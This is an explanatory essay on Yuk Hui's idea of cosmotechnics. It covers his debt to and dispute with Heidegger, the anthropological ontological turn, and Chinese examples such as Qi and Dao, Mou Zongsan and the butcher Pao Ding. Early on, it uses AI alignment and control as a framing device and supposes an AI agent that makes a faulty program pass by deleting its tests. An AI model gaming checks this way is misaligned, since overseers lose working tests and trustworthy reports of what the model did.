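# Yuk Hui's cosmotechnics and technodiversity as alternatives to a single logic of AI control

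## What is enframing, and what does Yuk Hui take from Heidegger?

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong, thinks that different societies have had different technics (his general word for all making and skilled practice), each bound up with its own picture of the cosmos and of how people ought to live. He calls such a bond a cosmotechnics. Most writers on the subject instead place the plough, the clock and the computer on a single line of development, along which some societies have travelled further than others. Hui hopes for technodiversity, a world in which several technics based on different ways of knowing and valuing exist side by side. He developed these ideas in an argument with Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), the German philosopher whose account of modern technology most philosophers of technology still have to address.

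According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *prof.dr. Y (Yuk) Hui*, his staff profile, Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong and then wrote a doctorate at Goldsmiths in London under Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher for whom human memory and the human sense of time depend on tools. He now holds the Chair of Human Conditions in Rotterdam and directs the university's institute for philosophy and technology. His main books are these:

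- *On the Existence of Digital Objects* (2016), on what kind of thing a digital item such as a file is.
- *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), his reply to Heidegger and the book in which he proposes cosmotechnics.
- *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), a philosophical history of self-regulating systems, from German thought around 1800 to cybernetics, the twentieth-century science of feedback.
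- *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021), which carries the argument into art.
- *Post-Europe* (2024), on philosophy once Europe no longer stands at its centre.
- *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), on the state and what Hui calls planetary thinking.
- *Kant Machine* (2026), on the limits of AI, by way of Immanuel Kant.

AI is the hardest case for anyone who believes in many technologies, and people who work on its safety usually speak of alignment and control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the norms that its makers or users intend. Control means preventing the system from doing damage even if alignment has failed, by monitoring it, limiting what it can reach and keeping the power to correct it or switch it off. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer on its own, to make a faulty program pass its tests. The agent could repair the program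 or delete the tests. Developers work on alignment when they train the model to repair the program, and on control when they have a second program inspect its changes and leave the final decision to a person. Both kinds of work assume that a person has an end and that the system should serve it. Heidegger questioned that assumption long before it could be applied to AI.

### The river and the power station

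Heidegger's 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology* starts from two common views of technology, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He combines them into what he calls the instrumental definition of technology, and he does not think this definition is false. His main example, a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, is more complicated than a sawmill in a Black Forest valley, but both are means to an end.

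Heidegger worries about where the instrumental definition of technology leads. If technology is a means, then the right way to relate to it is to handle it properly, to get it "spiritually in hand", and people want mastery all the more as technology threatens to slip from their control. If it is more than a means, it is no longer obvious that they should want mastery. Heidegger calls the instrumental definition correct but not yet true, because it identifies something real about a power plant but misses what matters most about it.

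To find out what it misses, he asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have counted four causes. Heidegger's example is a silver chalice, but the old wooden bridge over the Rhine, which he later compares with the power plant, also illustrates them. The bridge owes its existence to the timber, to the shape the timber takes on, to the crossing that the shape serves, and to the carpenter. A modern reader counts only the carpenter as a real cause, because the carpenter does something and gets a result. Heidegger claims that the Greeks understood the causes as four ways of being responsible for a thing, which together let it come into view, and that the carpenter's part is mostly to think the other three together. He calls this bringing-forth (*poiēsis*). It happens in nature too, though a blossom opens by itself, while a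 bridge needs someone else to bring it forth. *Technē*, the Greek word behind "technology", is the knowledge of the person who brings forth what does not bring itself forth. It is mainly the ability to see in advance what the timber can become, and handling tools is secondary.

This is a bold reading of the Greeks. Heidegger says flatly that Aristotle had no notion of a cause that produces an effect, yet Aristotle's list of causes includes the source from which a change begins, and one of his examples is the father of a child. But Heidegger mainly needs the Greek idea that making something is also a way of letting it show itself as something. From that he draws his first large claim, that technology is a way of revealing.

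Heidegger considers the objection that this account may fit carpentry, but that turbines seem different because they rest on modern physics. He answers that modern technology also reveals things, but in a different way, which he calls challenging. The wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for hundreds of years and left the river to flow. The power plant makes the river supply pressure to turn turbines, which drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables carries the current wherever someone wants it. Heidegger reverses the usual description by saying that the Rhine has been built into the power station. The river is now a supplier of water power because of what the station is.

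Heidegger calls whatever exists in this way, ready for the next step in a chain, standing-reserve (*Bestand*). Coal in a heap is standing-reserve, and so is an airliner on the runway, since all that counts about it is that it can take off on demand. He wants the word to mean more than "stock", because a thing in this condition has lost even the independence of an object that a person stands in front of and looks at. He grants that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as something on call for the tour groups that the holiday industry sends to inspect it.

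By that remark, Heidegger counts even the tourists' visit to contemplate the beauty of the water as one more way of putting the river on call. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) reads the example more gently. It explains the bridge as an invitation to contemplate that beauty, which the plant hides by valuing the water only for its energy. This is fair as a first approximation, and the essay also gives a good example of a forest that one can see as sacred or as so much wood. But Heidegger contrasts the dammed Rhine with a poem, Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine", rather than with the view tourists come to see.

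Heidegger draws the line between old and modern technics too sharply. His test for modern technics is whether people extract energy and store it. A windmill counts as old because its sails depend on the wind and store nothing. Yet millers were damming streams to store water for centuries before anyone generated electricity. Heidegger could answer that a millpond serves one village's grain and does not turn a whole river into a supply for any purpose. That answer is reasonable, but it suggests a difference of scale and connection, and he needs a difference in kind.

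### Enframing, the danger and releasement

Enframing (*Gestell*, ordinarily a frame or rack) is Heidegger's name for the essence of modern technology: the way of relating to the world in which everything shows up as a resource to be ordered. It is distinct from the machines themselves, since people build dams and turbines once rivers already look like power supplies to them. Enframing resembles an outlook, but Heidegger insists that nobody chose it, and a person can't simply set it aside. His example is a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather did. The lumber industry commands his work, whether he knows it or not, because paper mills need cellulose to make paper for newspapers and magazines. The engineer at a dam on the Rhine is in the same position. People become resources too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests, though never entirely, since they also do the ordering.

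Heidegger also argues that enframing began before modern machines. Power machinery developed only in the later eighteenth century, but seventeenth-century physicists had already begun to set nature up as a system of forces that can be calculated in advance. He therefore sees physics as an early sign of enframing, and does not regard modern technology as applied physics.

Heidegger therefore locates the danger in how people see themselves and the world, not in accidents such as a burst dam. He fears that people who meet nothing but resources will come to see themselves as resources, even while feeling like lords of the earth. He fears even more that ordering will drive out every other way in which things can appear, including bringing-forth, so that nobody remembers it was one way among others. Still, he refuses to call this fate. History has sent enframing to people (his word is "destining"),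 and those who recognize it as such already have a freer relation to it. He looks to art for help, partly because the Greeks also called art *technē*, but he says no one can tell whether art can give that help.

Two years later, in a speech in his home town of Messkirch, he described this freer relation in plainer words. He distinguishes calculative thinking, which plans and reckons towards a purpose, from meditative thinking, which considers the meaning of what is going on, and he grants that people need both. They can use technical devices and still let go of them, saying yes to their use and no to their domination. He calls this attitude releasement towards things (*Gelassenheit*), a word he borrowed from German mystics such as Meister Eckhart. Someone with this attitude switches on the lamp and does not curse the dam, but does not believe that "water-power supplier" is all that the Rhine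 is. In a dialogue that Heidegger wrote in 1944–45, the speakers place releasement outside the contrast between activity and passivity, because it is not a kind of willing.

In the Messkirch speech, Heidegger says that the decisive question for science has become how to tame atomic energies so that they do not "run away" and destroy everything. He is confident that people will manage it, but he thinks their success could bring a greater danger by dazzling them into accepting calculative thinking as the only kind there is. Heidegger was speaking of reactors, but the same argument applied to AI would imply that AI could be a misfortune even under perfect control.

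Releasement can change how a person relates to the dammed Rhine, but it doesn't remove the dam or help anyone decide whether to build one. Heidegger more or less accepts this. He says in the speech that no commission of statesmen, scientists or technicians can brake or direct the atomic age, and in the lecture that human activity can never directly counter the danger. Anyone who wants engineers to build something different has to go beyond him, as Hui wants to do.

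### What Hui keeps and what he disputes

In *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, Hui starts from Heidegger's 1953 lecture and accepts its description of the modern condition, in which every being has become something to measure, calculate and exploit. He extends this description to newer technologies. In his view, smart cities, the internet of things, social networks and large-scale automation all tend towards a uniform relation between people and technics, one of "intensive quantification and control". Like Heidegger, he rejects the instrumental definition of technology, but he adds a historical example of his own. After the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, Chinese reformers tried to import Western machines as mere instruments while leaving Chinese thought unchanged. Hui argues that they failed because the technology changed the foundations of that thought.

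Hui also adopts Heidegger's sharp break between the old and the modern. He uses "technics" for making in general, "*technē*" for the Greek conception of it, and "technology" for the radical turn that began in modern Europe and led, through increasing automation, to enframing. The problem that the millpond raises for Heidegger therefore applies to Hui as well.

In Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking*, an interview about his later work, Hui still follows Heidegger in holding that Western philosophy ends in modern technology, as thinking turns into calculation and a science that began in Europe spreads over the planet. He also shares some of Heidegger's hope. In e-flux's *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 2*, he points out that for Heidegger the unconcealment the Greeks knew in *technē* remains possible within modern technology. Hui himself looks to art for access to what the poet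 Rilke called "the Open", a way of seeing the world without turning it into objects.

Hui disputes that the path from Greek *technē* to the power station on the Rhine is the history of technics as such. He takes it to be the history of Europe's technics, and he thinks that a Chinese philosophy of technology which borrows it whole will reach an impasse. Heidegger found eager readers in East Asia, some of whom identified releasement with *wu wei*, the Daoist idea of non-action. Hui understands the attraction but distrusts it, because it lets Eastern thinkers contribute wisdom while tacitly accepting that there is only one technology, the Western one. He finds the same assumption in Heidegger, who wrote in his notebooks of the 1940s that technology is necessarily "international" whereas thinking needs a home and a people. Heidegger's membership of the Nazi Party until 1945 makes the reference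 to a people suspect, and Hui, who wants room for local ways of thinking, says expressly that he is not defending any cultural purity.

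## Why does Hui say there is no single technology?

There is a trivial sense in which everybody agrees that technology is plural. Bridges are not boats, and no two bridges are quite alike. Hui means something stronger when he speaks of many cosmotechnics. He does not number his steps, but his argument in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* runs roughly like this:

1. People everywhere make and use things, and in doing so they extend their bodies and store their memories outside themselves.
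2. Technics still takes different forms, and develops at different speeds, from one culture to another, and material circumstances alone do not explain why.
3. The rest of the explanation lies in cosmology, a culture's picture of how the world hangs together and where people belong in it. A cosmology enables some kinds of technics and constrains others.
4. Cosmologies differ, and the one that prevails in the modern West is not the neutral standard for the rest.
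5. Therefore there is no single technology of which some cultures have more and others less. There are many cosmotechnics.

Few people would dispute that all humans have technics. Hui's argument depends on whether cosmology explains what circumstances do not, and on whether it explains differences in technics itself or only in what people think about technics.

### The wheel and its spokes

Hui begins from the work of André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986), a French anthropologist who studied prehistoric tools. On Leroi-Gourhan's account, human evolution took a new direction once our ancestors had their hands free and began to transfer functions of the body to objects. A flint blade took over work from the teeth, and much later writing took over work from memory. All human beings do this, so peoples who never met often arrive at similar inventions. Leroi-Gourhan called this common direction the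 technical tendency, and the particular form an invention takes in one place a technical fact. The tendency is necessary, while technical facts are accidental because they arise when the tendency meets thousands of local coincidences. For example, the invention of the wheel belongs to the tendency, but whether the wheel has spokes is a technical fact.

Hui accepts this but finds it incomplete. He objects that Leroi-Gourhan followed single tools through time to draw up family trees and rankings that hold for every culture, and so treated technics as something that develops on its own. Leroi-Gourhan focused on technics because most ethnographers, he lamented, gave it their first chapter and then hurried on to religion and society. But his method can use only the "milieu", the local surroundings, to explain why one people's technics develops faster than another's or in another direction. Hui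 wants to add social, cultural and above all metaphysical conditions.

The spokes themselves do little to support Hui's argument. A spoked wheel is lighter than a solid disc, and the earliest known examples, from around 2000 BC, belonged to horse-drawn chariots, for which weight mattered a great deal. This explanation doesn't involve cosmology. A famous passage of the *Laozi*, one of the founding texts of Daoism, describes a wheel whose thirty spokes share one hub, and attributes the cart's usefulness to the empty space in the middle. A reader of the *Laozi* may see in a cartwheel a lesson about the usefulness of emptiness that a European wheelwright probably never drew from it. But the lesson doesn't change the wheel. If cosmology only affected technics in this way, Hui would have no case against Leroi-Gourhan.

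Hui presents the conflict as an antinomy, Kant's term for a pair of opposed claims that both seem provable. In the 2016 book, the thesis is that technics is anthropologically universal, and that differences between cultures depend on how much circumstances alter the technical tendency. The antithesis is that technics is not anthropologically universal, because the cosmologies of different cultures affect their technologies, and technics is autonomous only within a cosmological setting. *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui, 2017) shortens the thesis to the claim that technology is a human universal, which externalizes memory and frees the organs. Its antithesis is that particular cosmologies, which go beyond function and utility, enable and constrain technology.

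Hui wants his readers to accept both the thesis and the antithesis. Kant resolved some of his antinomies by showing that both sides can be true if each applies only within its own domain, as with human freedom and natural causality. Hui's solution in *Recursivity and Contingency* is similar, treating the two sides as two dimensions of technology, one universal and one local. This works for his 2017 wording but not quite for his 2016 wording, in which the thesis includes an explanation of cultural differences that the antithesis rejects. Hui has to drop that explanation and keep the part about body and memory. The two statements are then compatible, and they seem contradictory only because "technics" means the general human activity in one and its particular forms in the other.

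### The definition and its three parts

Hui's preliminary definition of cosmotechnics is "the unification between the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities". He uses "cosmic order" to mean how a culture takes the world to be arranged, including any gods, animals or ancestors in it. He points out that the phrase is a tautology, since the Greek *kosmos* already means order. The moral order covers what people owe to one another and to other beings. Technical activities include both craft and art.

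Hui illustrates this with an example from the British anthropologist Tim Ingold. Cree hunters in north-eastern Canada say that reindeer are easy to kill because the animals offer themselves to the hunter, out of good will or even love. The cosmic order here is a world in which an animal can make an offer. It is also a moral order, since the hunter is receiving something and isn't free to treat the animal as he likes. He lives out both orders through the technical activity of tracking and killing the animal, which without this belief would only be a way of getting meat.

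In *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, Pavanini argues that the unification is "inaugural", meaning that technical practices establish a culture's cosmic and moral orders and keep them connected, rather than joining orders that already exist. Pavanini's example is the ritual use of mind-altering substances. The community fixes the dose, time and setting, and by taking the substance together its members reach the gods and renew their duties to one another. Without the practice, neither those gods nor that bond would exist. This reading of "unification" is persuasive, and it saves Hui from having to say what a cosmology without technics would look like. But it also makes it harder to treat cosmology as a cause of technics, as Hui's argument requires.

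Modern technology also fits the definition of cosmotechnics. Its cosmos is a stock of exploitable resources, and its moral order is roughly that people should master nature for their own good. Hui says both that modern people have a cosmotechnics and that technics became totally detached from cosmology in the modern period, which looks inconsistent. He seems to reconcile the two claims with the word "overt". Modern people no longer have any explicit idea of how their technics and their cosmos belong together, though the two still do. Hui therefore can't object to modern technology for lacking a cosmology, only for what its cosmology is like, or for the fact that it passes for no cosmology at all and leaves no room for others.

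### What Hui owes to the anthropologists

The claim that the modern West's cosmology is one among several comes from anthropology. From the 1990s onwards, anthropologists including Philippe Descola, Eduardo Viveiros de Castro and Bruno Latour came to treat other peoples' statements about the world as accounts of what exists. Earlier anthropologists had mostly treated them as beliefs about a nature that Western science describes correctly. This change is called the ontological turn, after ontology, the study of what exists.

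Descola sorts the world's ontologies by whether they treat other beings as having an inner life like ours and a body like ours. In naturalism, the modern Western view, animals share our physical make-up but not our kind of mind. In animism, they have an inner life like ours but different bodies. In totemism, people and certain other beings are alike in both respects. In analogism, every being differs from every other in both, so people look for correspondences between them. Descola finds that naturalism is recent even in Europe, where analogism still prevailed in the Renaissance. Viveiros de Castro goes further, drawing on Amazonian accounts in which a peccary, a kind of wild pig, sees itself as the hunter. He concludes that there are many natures, whereas Western relativists had allowed only for many cultures.

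Hui extends this from nature to technics. If the opposition of nature and culture is one culture's way of dividing up the world, then a technology that rests on it is one culture's technology. He also uses naturalism to explain that technology's success. People who believe that they ought to master nature, and that they can do so through nature's own laws, will build machines that confirm their belief.

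Hui complains, however, that the anthropologists write about plants, animals, spirits and the dead but say little about technology. Descola speaks of "practice", which lets him avoid opposing nature to technics but also obscures technology. Hui's objection is also political. He thinks other cultures can't resume their interrupted cosmologies once Europe gives up naturalism, although a European philosopher may imagine they can. In his view, colonisation and modern machinery have changed these cultures so much that the global technological condition is now their own. He therefore rejects any simple return to indigenous nature and asks how people could take over modern technology within a different framework.

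*On Cosmotechnics* (2017) relates the ontological turn to technology. In it, Hui draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wanted to end the antagonism between culture and technics. Simondon described a television antenna as almost magical. It is rigid, but it points towards a distant transmitter and stands on the kind of high place that earlier peoples singled out as powerful, so it joins the network to the landscape. Hui takes this as a hint that a cosmotechnics is possible with modern devices, though as far as he knows Simondon never developed the idea.

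Hui's criticism of Descola is partly fair. According to Pavanini, Descola holds that small shifts in people's relations with the world transform those relations and that technical progress in itself does not, though he admits that a technical system sometimes changes an ontology in turn. Hui objects that any change in technical life directly alters the ontology. Yet he also suggests that the absence of a developed theory of time and geometry in China may have conditioned the course of Chinese technology, which puts cosmology first, much as Descola does. Pavanini notices that Hui wavers and proposes that cosmology and technology shape each other in a circle. This is sensible and fits Hui's interest in feedback. But if the influence runs both ways, appealing to cosmology alone explains very little, and Hui would have to show which way it ran in each case.

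### The charge against Heidegger

Heidegger carefully separates Greek *technē* from modern enframing, but Hui objects that he recognizes no other kinds of technics. After the Greeks, Hui writes, Heidegger leaves room for only a single homogeneous "machination" (*Machenschaft*, an earlier word of Heidegger's for enframing), which is calculable, international and even planetary. Chinese, Indian or Amazonian technics then has no place in the history except as something that Western technics overruns.

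Hui's evidence comes largely from the *Black Notebooks*, Heidegger's private notebooks, published from 2014. Besides the passage in which technology is necessarily "international", he cites a remark from between 1942 and 1948, before the Communist Party came to power. Heidegger writes that if communism should come to rule in China, one can assume that "only in this way does China become 'free' for technology". Hui reads this bitterly. He thinks that becoming free for technology means losing the ability to reflect on it and transform it, and he finds that Chinese thinkers in the following decades did fail to raise the question. So he does not dispute the forecast, but he objects that Heidegger could see no course for China except to succumb.

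Hui draws a good deal from two sentences by Heidegger, one of which is a question. Directly after the remark, Heidegger asks what this process is, and he does not answer there. Hui's essay calls the remark a "verdict", but it reads as a conjecture.

Hui's 2016 book also says that Heidegger, like others, treats technics as a human universal with the same functions everywhere. This isn't accurate, because Heidegger believed that modern technology came from one place. In his 1943 lectures on Heraclitus, he says that there is only an Occidental technology and that it is the consequence of philosophy and nothing else. A thing can spread from one place to everywhere without belonging to human nature, as the Latin alphabet has nearly done. Hui's later essay correctly says that Heidegger saw technology as "international (not universal)".

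How far Hui and Heidegger disagree depends on what Heidegger meant by *Technik*, a German word that covers both what Hui calls technics and what he calls technology. If Heidegger's 1943 claim was about modern technology, Hui agrees with him that it came from the West. If it was about technics in general, it sounds absurd given artefacts such as Chinese bronzes, but even here Hui is closer to him than one would expect. Hui's own hypothesis is that technics "as it is defined by certain European philosophers" never existed in China. He means that the Chinese had plenty of skills and artefacts but never grouped them under the concept that the Greeks formed.

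Hui compares myths about the origin of technics. In Greece, the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods, so technics begins in a rebellion that sets humans above the animals. In China, fire, farming and medicine come from ancient sages such as Shennong, the divine farmer, who tasted hundreds of plants at the risk of poisoning himself. Technics here is a benefit conferred by wise rulers and involves no rebellion. Hui doesn't claim that these myths caused anything by themselves, but he infers that philosophers who trace all technics to Prometheus are generalising from one case.

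The charge still holds in part, because Heidegger never asked whether these other beginnings deserve a philosophy of their own, or whether anyone could still draw on them. Hui treats this omission as a reason to extend Heidegger's work. Digital Milieu's *For a Cosmotechnical Event* includes the abstract of his essay in honour of Stiegler and the American philosopher Don Ihde, in which he offers cosmotechnics as the way to integrate and extend all three thinkers by taking account of historical, cultural and geopolitical difference.

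### Does a turbine work the same everywhere?

The most serious objection to Hui's argument is that it moves from "people understand technics differently" to "technics is different". A water turbine, for example, delivers power P = ηρgQH, where η is its efficiency, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration of gravity, Q the flow and H the height of the drop. With a drop of 100 metres, a flow of 50 cubic metres a second and an efficiency of 90 per cent, it delivers about 44 megawatts, in Sichuan or on the Rhine, whatever cosmology its engineers believe in.

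Hui accepts this. In a passage of the 2016 book that Pavanini quotes, he grants that technical devices, as extensions of our organs, are "somatically and functionally universal", but adds that they are not necessarily "cosmologically universal". They acquire different meanings beyond what they do for the body. Elsewhere he writes that people in different cultures may not perceive or reflect on technics in the same way. If this were all he meant, it would follow only that there is no single attitude to technology. That is true, but it is no reason to expect a different kind of dam.

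Pavanini compares drug use in different societies, where much the same practice can have opposite functions. In some societies the ritual use of a drug binds people together, while in the modern West drugs often serve people at the margins as an escape. Pavanini also applies this to Aboriginal Australians, among whom imported alcohol replaced older, ritually managed substances after colonisation. That comparison is loose, because alcohol is a different drug, and people who had lost their land were suffering from more than a change of cosmology. Still, it is reasonable to say that a thing's purpose can vary while its chemistry does not, and that designers build things to serve a purpose.

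The claim Hui needs, then, seems to be that a cosmology influences which devices people build, how they develop them, where they put them and what they refuse to build. He asserts something like this when he writes that cosmological thinking drives and constrains technics. His best short example is Chinese medicine, whose practitioners describe the body in the terms they use for the cosmos, such as yin and yang. European anatomy would not have led anyone to its needle points. Chinese medicine, with its own stock of techniques, also found something that works for everyone. In the early 1970s the chemist Tu Youyou, looking for a malaria drug, took a hint from the fourth-century physician Ge Hong, who had prescribed sweet wormwood steeped in water. The compound she extracted, artemisinin, kills the parasite in any patient. Hui does not use this example, and it supports him only in part, since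 Ge Hong may have owed the remedy more to trial and error than to any doctrine. But it shows that someone can believe in a single physics and still believe in several paths of invention.

The evidence is thinner on larger questions, such as whether Chinese thinkers' lack of interest in time and geometry helped to shape their country's technology. Hui illustrates his own essay with the clock tower of Su Song (1020–1101), in which a waterwheel with an escapement and a chain drive turned an armillary sphere, a model of the circles of the heavens. Its designers knew a good deal about measuring time and about the geometry of the sky. Hui answers that calendar devices in different cultures may look alike while the interpretations of time behind them differ, and that these interpretations affect how people use and perceive the devices. But this doesn't show that differences in perception lead technology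 to develop differently. Nor does Hui rule out other explanations, such as the price of labour, the supply of coal, state policy or the pressure of war. He says he isn't writing an economic and social history of technology and wants to get beyond that level. That is a legitimate choice for a philosopher, but it leaves his premise about cosmology plausible rather than established.

Critics also want more examples from the present. *Technology After Hegemony*, a review of *Art and Cosmotechnics* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, says that Hui spends little time on what the artistic process he recommends would look like and prefers to reconstruct the ideas of Heidegger and the sinologist François Jullien. Hui had conceded in 2017 that what he had said was not enough for a programme and only explained the motive for a larger project.

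Pavanini has a different worry, that people who study another culture's cosmotechnics do so through their own culture's habits of writing, drawing and calculating, and so risk reading their own categories into it. The word "cosmotechnics" is a small example, since it combines two Greek terms. Viveiros de Castro similarly remarked that Descola's scheme of four ontologies is bound to express mainly one of them. Pavanini proposes making the comparison explicit and examining one's own techniques of knowledge along with the other culture's.

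Hui anticipated this objection, and he admits that his generalisations have their limits and prejudices. He starts from the Chinese terms Qi (tool) and Dao (way) rather than looking for Chinese equivalents of *technē* and *physis* (nature), because that search would force Chinese thought into Greek categories. He then traces how thinkers joined and separated Qi and Dao over more than two thousand years.

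## What does Chinese thought offer as another cosmotechnics?

Qi (器) means something that takes up space, such as a pot, a knife or a cart. Hui illustrates this with the character's etymology, in which four mouths, or containers, surround a dog that guards them. Dao (道) means a way or path, and Chinese philosophers also use the word for the way the whole world goes, which no one can point to. An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes*, a divination manual that became a Confucian classic, places Dao "above forms" and Qi "below forms". In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview with Gardels for the magazine Noema, Hui calls the pair "the soul and the machine, so to speak".

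A ritual vessel best shows how the two belong together. A bronze cup holds wine like any other cup, but people who offer wine from it to their ancestors, on the right day and in the right order, also take up their place among the living, the dead and heaven. Hui concludes from a long section on such vessels in the *Book of Rites*, another Confucian classic, that people can maintain morality only by using them properly. He told Gardels that people then understood morality as an appreciation of the kindness of heaven and earth, so the word doesn't refer here to a code of rules. The ancients also thought that heaven and human beings respond to each other, as one string sounds when someone plucks another, and Hui follows the historian Joseph Needham in calling this resonance. For example, officials had to put off executions in spring because heaven was then bringing things to life.

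Against this background, Hui's hypothesis that China never had technics in the European philosophers' sense seems less odd. Modern Chinese has words for technology, *jishu* and *keji*, but translators coined them recently, and Hui thinks they give the false impression that Chinese thinkers had always used the category. The word for "metaphysics" has a similar history. Hui explains in e-flux's *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics* that Japanese scholars first translated many Western terms into Chinese characters, and China then adopted them. For "metaphysics", the scholars chose the old phrase about what lies above forms.

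Hui relies largely on Mou Zongsan to explain why people who saw tools as part of a moral cosmos would also develop them differently.

### Mou Zongsan's moral metaphysics

Mou Zongsan (1909–1995) belonged to the New Confucians, philosophers who tried to revive Chinese thought in Taiwan and Hong Kong after the Second World War. He developed his position against Kant, much as Hui did against Heidegger. Kant held that people know things only as they appear to the senses, as phenomena. They cannot know the noumenon, the thing as it is in itself, because that would take intellectual intuition, a kind of direct insight that human beings lack. Kant thought this limit also applies to freedom, so people have to act as though they were free without ever knowing that they are.

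When Mou read this, he thought that Kant's noumenon was what Chinese philosophy was about, and he believed that people can reach it through moral experience. The Confucian Mencius observed that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm at once, before thinking of any advantage. Mou saw this response as more than a psychological fact, because through it a person touches the same order that moves heaven. He concluded that Kant had only a metaphysics of morals, an inquiry into what morality presupposes, while the Chinese had a moral metaphysics, an account of reality that starts from moral experience.

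Hui relies on this to claim that in China the cosmic order was already a moral order, so uniting Qi with Dao also united those two orders. He also takes seriously Mou's answer to Needham's question of why modern science did not arise in China, which had been ahead of Europe in many techniques. Mou argued that Chinese thinkers attended to phenomena mainly to reach what lies above them, and so had little motive to analyse them for their own sake. He thought the moral heart-mind could hold itself back and become an observer that analyses and calculates, and that China would then have modern science without giving up its tradition.

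Hui rejects this remedy as idealist. Mou writes as if the mind comes first and then decides to accept technology, whereas Hui, a pupil of Stiegler, thinks that tools have always shaped the mind. He suspects that the New Confucians failed to cope with modernisation because they never thought seriously about technics.

Mou's diagnosis is open to doubt too. His "Chinese philosophy" owes much to the Neo-Confucians of the Song and Ming dynasties (960–1644), who looked for ultimate truth in the individual's own nature and heart-mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qing Philosophy*, thought under the Qing, the next dynasty, was in many ways a negative reaction to them and a rupture in its own right, despite much continuity. Many Qing scholars preferred to date texts, study calendars and recover lost mathematics. They analysed phenomena patiently but produced no equivalent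 of Newton, so China must have lacked something besides a motive for analysis.

### Pao Ding's knife

Hui takes an example of Dao in the use of a tool from the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism. The butcher Pao Ding ("Cook Ding" in many translations) is cutting up an ox for a duke, Wen Huei, and tells him that he loves Dao, which goes beyond skill. When he began, he saw only the whole ox. After three years he saw only its parts. Now he works by intuition, without using his eyes. He follows the ox's natural structure, splitting it along the main seams and guiding the knife into the big cavities, so he never touches a vein or a tendon, let alone a large bone.

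Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, on thousands of oxen, and it looks as if it has just come off the whetstone. It lasts because it hardly ever touches anything hard. A good butcher, he explains, needs a new knife every year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad one needs a new knife every month because he cuts through bones. Pao Ding guides his blade through the gaps in the joints, where he says there is plenty of room because the edge has no thickness. When he reaches a difficult spot, he slows down and feels for the way through. The duke replies that he has now learned how to live.

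Hui treats the duke's reply as the key to the story. The story comes from a chapter on caring for life, and he thinks it is about living rather than technics. He does draw one lesson about technics from it, which is that perfecting the tool or the skill cannot perfect technics, since only Dao completes it. A sharper knife would not have helped the bad butcher for long. Hui adds that a knife that does its work without going blunt "fully realizes itself as a knife". The bad butcher arguably treats knives as standing-reserve, using them up and ordering more.

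Some of this is also found outside China and is compatible with efficiency. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recommends dividing a subject at its natural joints rather than hacking at it like a clumsy butcher, and any engineer would value a blade that stays sharp for nineteen years. But Pao Ding isn't trying to save knives, and the duke takes his account as advice about conduct. His harmony with the ox does not benefit the ox, so any moral order in the story has to lie in the butcher's restraint.

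It is also hard to extend the story to industry. By the late nineteenth century, Chicago's meatpackers hung carcasses from an overhead rail and moved them past a row of men, each of whom made the same cut all day. The cuts followed the joints, much as Pao Ding's did, because that was the easiest way through. But the knowledge of the whole animal was now built into the line's layout, and no one on the line needed to spend three years learning to see an ox. A factory can copy Pao Ding's efficient cutting, which a manager would have wanted anyway, but not the rest of his art, which consists of one person's long attention to one kind of thing.

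In another story in the *Zhuangzi*, an old gardener climbs down into his well and carries up water in a jar. A disciple of Confucius tells him about the well-sweep, a device that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener knows about it but would be ashamed to use it because, he says, people who have machines get machine hearts. Hui can't adopt the gardener's position, since he doesn't reject modern technology.

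The Dujiangyan irrigation works in Sichuan would suit Hui better. Li Bing, a governor for the state of Qin, began them around 256 BC. His engineers split the Min River with a long levee instead of damming it. The shape of the channels sends a larger share of the water towards the fields in the dry season and carries much of the silt and floodwater away from them, and the system still irrigates the plain. This looks like Pao Ding's method applied to a river, although the builders also had to cut through a hill. Engineers can evidently work with a river's own tendencies on a large scale, but the harvests also helped Qin to conquer its rivals.

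Hui calls the story of the butcher only an example from antiquity, which needs a much longer history around it. In his conversation with e-flux, he said he couldn't explain how to bring the unknown into technology as concretely as one adds a parameter to an algorithm, and that such an answer would close off thinking. The Los Angeles Review of Books cites something closer to an industrial example from his first book. At a workshop of the W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, a European programmer suggested ordering all objects like a family tree. Participants from China and Japan pointed out that their languages have different characters for relatives on the father's and the mother's side, so the model would cause difficulties. In this case a local way of classifying things matters to the design of a global system, but the difficulty comes from kinship terms, not from Dao.

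### How Qi and Dao came apart

The first half of Hui's 2016 book tells the longer history as a series of crises, after each of which thinkers tried to reunite Qi and Dao. When the Zhou dynasty declined, before 256 BC, Confucians tried to restore the rites and the proper use of their vessels. After Buddhism arrived from India, a literary movement of the Tang dynasty (618–907) called for a return to ancient prose, and Hui reads this as resistance in the name of Qi and Dao. The early Neo-Confucians worked out a materialist theory of *ch'i*, the "breath". Under the Ming, Song Yingxing's encyclopaedia of crafts (1637) explained pottery by the combined work of water and fire on earth. In the eighteenth century, Zhang Xuecheng argued that Dao shows itself in history and changes with it.

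Chinese thinkers described the relation between Qi and Dao differently over time. Qi illuminates Dao, carries it, or serves it, and in one version Dao serves Qi. The first two formulas echo slogans about literature. The Tang writer Liu Zongyuan held that writing should illuminate the Way (Dao), and Zhou Dunyi, in the eleventh century, that it should carry it. Zhang Xuecheng called the Confucian classics themselves vessels. So for long stretches of this history, the "tool" is a text or a ritual object. Song Yingxing is an exception because he writes about kilns and looms, but he predicted in his preface that ambitious scholars would toss his book aside, since it had nothing to do with getting into office. Debates about Qi and Dao therefore probably had little influence on what craftsmen made.

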